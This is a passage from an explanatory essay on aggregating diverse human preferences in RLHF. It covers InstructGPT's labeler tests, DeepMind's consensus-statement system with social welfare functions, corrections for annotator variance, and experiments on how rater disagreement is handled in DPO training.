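This is good evidence for a company choosing between InstructGPT and GPT-3. It is much weaker evidence that one reward suits everybody, because GPT-3 was easy to beat. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 returned four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a mostly correct explanation. Ruth and Tomas would both prefer the explanation. The team would have had to compare InstructGPT with a model trained on the labels of people like Ruth to find out how much she lost from pooling.

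The held-out labelers also came from the same vendors as the training labelers, Upwork and Scale AI, though they did not take the screening test. The vendors' labelers on this project were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Similar results in two such groups are weak evidence about people whom neither vendor would have supplied. The five-group test could also miss a minority spread evenly across the groups. A harder test would put everyone who favors long answers in the same group and hold that group out.

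The choice of prompts also limits what the win rates can show. About 46% of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the dataset was in English, and controversial topics came up only occasionally. If a labeler disagreed with the pooled reward on 5% of prompts and rejected InstructGPT's answer every time, an 85% win rate would fall by at most five points, and its margin of error is already three points either way. A serious disagreement about a few topics would therefore barely change the overall rate. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and asked for more study of broader groups and of prompts on which people disagree.

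### Modeling people first

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that models each person's preferences and then combines them by an explicit rule. The team asked small groups of people in the UK questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Each person wrote a short opinion, and a language model with 70 billion parameters used the opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might endorse.

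A reward model then took the question, one person's written opinion and one draft as input, and predicted how much that person would agree with the draft. Because the written opinion replaces an annotator code, the model can make predictions for people who gave no training labels. The team recruited new participants for every session.

Participants rated every statement twice, which none of the five RLHF projects reported doing. Bakker and colleagues used the repeated ratings to remove people who were inconsistent with themselves, then turned the remaining ratings into pairwise choices and trained the reward model on those.

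To choose a draft, the system combines the predicted scores with a social welfare function, a rule that turns several people's benefits into one number. If $u_i$ is the benefit to person $i$ and $n$ is the number of people, the rule is:

$$W_\alpha=\Big(\big(u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}\big)/n\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At $\alpha=0$, the rule gives the average score. As $\alpha$ grows, the result approaches the score of the least satisfied person. At $\alpha=1$, where the formula is undefined, the rule multiplies the scores and takes the $n$th root.

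Suppose three people score one draft 6, 6 and 2, and all score another draft 4.5. The first has the higher average, 4.67 against 4.5. The second wins at $\alpha=1$, by 4.5 to 4.16, and also wins if only the lowest score counts. A team using this system has to choose between these outcomes and can tell its users which one it chose.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of prompted language models more than 70% of the time. They also preferred their favorite of the system's statements to their favorite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. On questions that had split a group, one of the system's statements got at least mild agreement from every member in 41% of rounds.

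The researchers also left out some people's opinions without telling them. Those people agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. So the system was responding to particular opinions, not only writing text that anybody would like.

It is less clear how much of this came from modeling individuals. The same language model without the reward model already did well, and adding the ranking step raised agreement by a small but statistically reliable amount. Changing the welfare function did not reliably change the average or the lowest agreement in a group. Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximizing the average already favored statements acceptable to both majorities and minorities.

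Two features of the setup may also have obscured differences between the rules. All 16 drafts came from a model designed to find agreement, so they may have presented few sharp trade-offs. The reward model also learned from each person's choices between statements, and those choices don't set the common zero point needed for a rule that protects the least satisfied person.

Unlike this system, an assistant usually doesn't have the reader's opinion. But a company could collect opinions from a panel that represents its users, score each response for each member, and train one policy on the combined score. A panel of 1,000 would need 1,000 reward scores per response, which takes a lot of computation, but the company could still ship a single model.

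### What a single policy can learn

Shirali and colleagues worked out how much a team must know about its annotators to train one policy on their average score. Anonymous labels are not enough even to rank two responses by that average, but a little information about the annotators allows an approximate correction.

Let $d$ be the difference between one person's scores for responses A and B, and $\bar d$ its average across people. Ordinary training assumes that people choose A with probability $\sigma(\bar d)$. Shirali and colleagues add a term for how much people differ:

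$$P(A\succ B)\approx\sigma(\bar d)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

The factor $\sigma''$ measures how the logistic curve bends at the average. In the earlier example, where the population is split 70 to 30, A wins 52% of comparisons even though the average favors B. The uncorrected formula predicts 38%, and the corrected one predicts 53%.

To estimate the variance, the team needs only pairs of labels known to come from the same person. It trains a model to predict how often one person makes both choices in a pair. The model can then estimate how often someone would choose A both times if asked the same question twice, independently. If $p$ is a person's probability of choosing A, this is the average of $p^2$ across people. Subtracting the square of the average $p$ gives the variance in people's choice probabilities, which the method converts to a variance in scores. Nobody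 has to answer the same question twice, but the estimate depends on how well the model generalizes from pairs of different questions.

A team can learn the average exactly if everyone in a population belongs to one of several types and someone of each type judges every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that the team can do this by keeping only the comparisons on which all types agree and training on them with a slightly modified loss.

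Under the Bradley-Terry model, unanimous choices can reveal the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose Tomas prefers the short necklace answer by 1 unit and Ruth prefers the long one by 4. Because both choose with some randomness, they sometimes agree. They both pick the long answer with probability $0.269\times0.982\approx0.264$ and the short one with probability $0.731\times0.018\approx0.013$. The ratio is about 20, or $e^3$, where 3 is the sum of their preferences for the long answer, $4-1$. Dividing by two gives the average, 1.5.

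The method discards the other 72% of cases, in which Ruth and Tomas disagree. With more types, unanimity becomes rare. Forty annotators who each pick the usual winner 84% of the time would all agree on about one comparison in a thousand. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO's does, can be sure to find the best policy for the average only if it ignores every comparison on which types disagree.

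A team can avoid the waste by going back to reward models. It fits a reward for each type using all of that type's labels, averages the rewards, relabels the comparisons according to the average, and trains one policy as usual. This requires extra training and storage, though sharing most parameters between people reduces both.

In a simulation, the researchers relabeled Anthropic's public comparisons as if the judges were three equally common types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A pooled reward model ranked responses in the same order as the average score in 89.6% of test cases. Training on unanimous choices raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The researchers lost no comparisons because they could redraw the simulated choices until all three types agreed. A team using real annotators could not do this. In this setting,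 pooling caused a noticeable but modest number of mistakes.

Shirali and colleagues call how to combine people's preferences a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Ouyang and colleagues had similarly written that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, labelers from that group should perhaps count for more.

### More than one default

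A company can also question whether one model needs one default behavior. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups, or easily adjusted to represent them, so that people who endorse different values could use different models. They noted that someone must still decide which groups to include and how people can opt out, and that a model made for one group can affect everyone else.

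InstructGPT already let users change its behavior to some extent. It followed explicit limits, such as answering in two paragraphs or less, more often than GPT-3 did. Ruth can therefore ask for a detailed answer, but people who don't think to ask still get the default, which the pooled labels determine.

A model could also vary its answers in the same proportions as people's views. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains a model to match the distribution of people's answers to questions about values. This makes sense when the goal is to represent a population's opinions, but it works less well for matters of taste when the model doesn't know the reader. If 70% of readers want the short necklace answer, always giving it pleases 70% of readers, while giving it at random 70% of the time pleases only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$.

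Sometimes one answer can satisfy people with different views. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. A response can explain both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In the paper's study, 106 of the 107 prompts had at least one answer that two of the three judges accepted. This helps a company that wants one default, because an answer that most people accept may often exist, even if many of them would have preferred a different one.

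### Training on each group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested what happens when training ratings come from different groups. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities of chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Then they used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different subsets of the ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

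Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware responses about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. So the choice of annotators affects how a model behaves, though the effects here were small.

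People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings. A separate model for women would still have to combine the judgments of women who disagree with each other, so conditioning on groups reduces the problem of combining judgments but doesn't remove it.

### Five treatments of the same ratings

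How the researchers handled disagreement made a much larger difference than whose ratings they used. About three people had rated each response, and they gave different ratings in roughly 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the models on each version:

| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
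| Average the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | roughly 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the most common one. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety and that majority votes suppress it.

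The amount of data explains some of the pattern, especially the poor result for unanimous ratings. It cannot explain why averaging did better than majority voting, since both left one rating per response. A more likely reason is that three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings. The researchers broke these ties at random, so the "majority" was one person's opinion, and majority voting did only slightly better than keeping a single rating. Averaging ratings of 1, 2 and 5 keeps some information from all three people.

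This is evidence against discarding minority ratings before training, but not against pooling. All five versions used the same DPO loss, which does not depend on who gave each rating, and the most successful version pooled every rating. The experiment also measured success only by GPT-4o-mini's toxicity score. It did not test whether the people who disagreed were happier with the resulting models, or whether modeling them separately would have pleased more of them.
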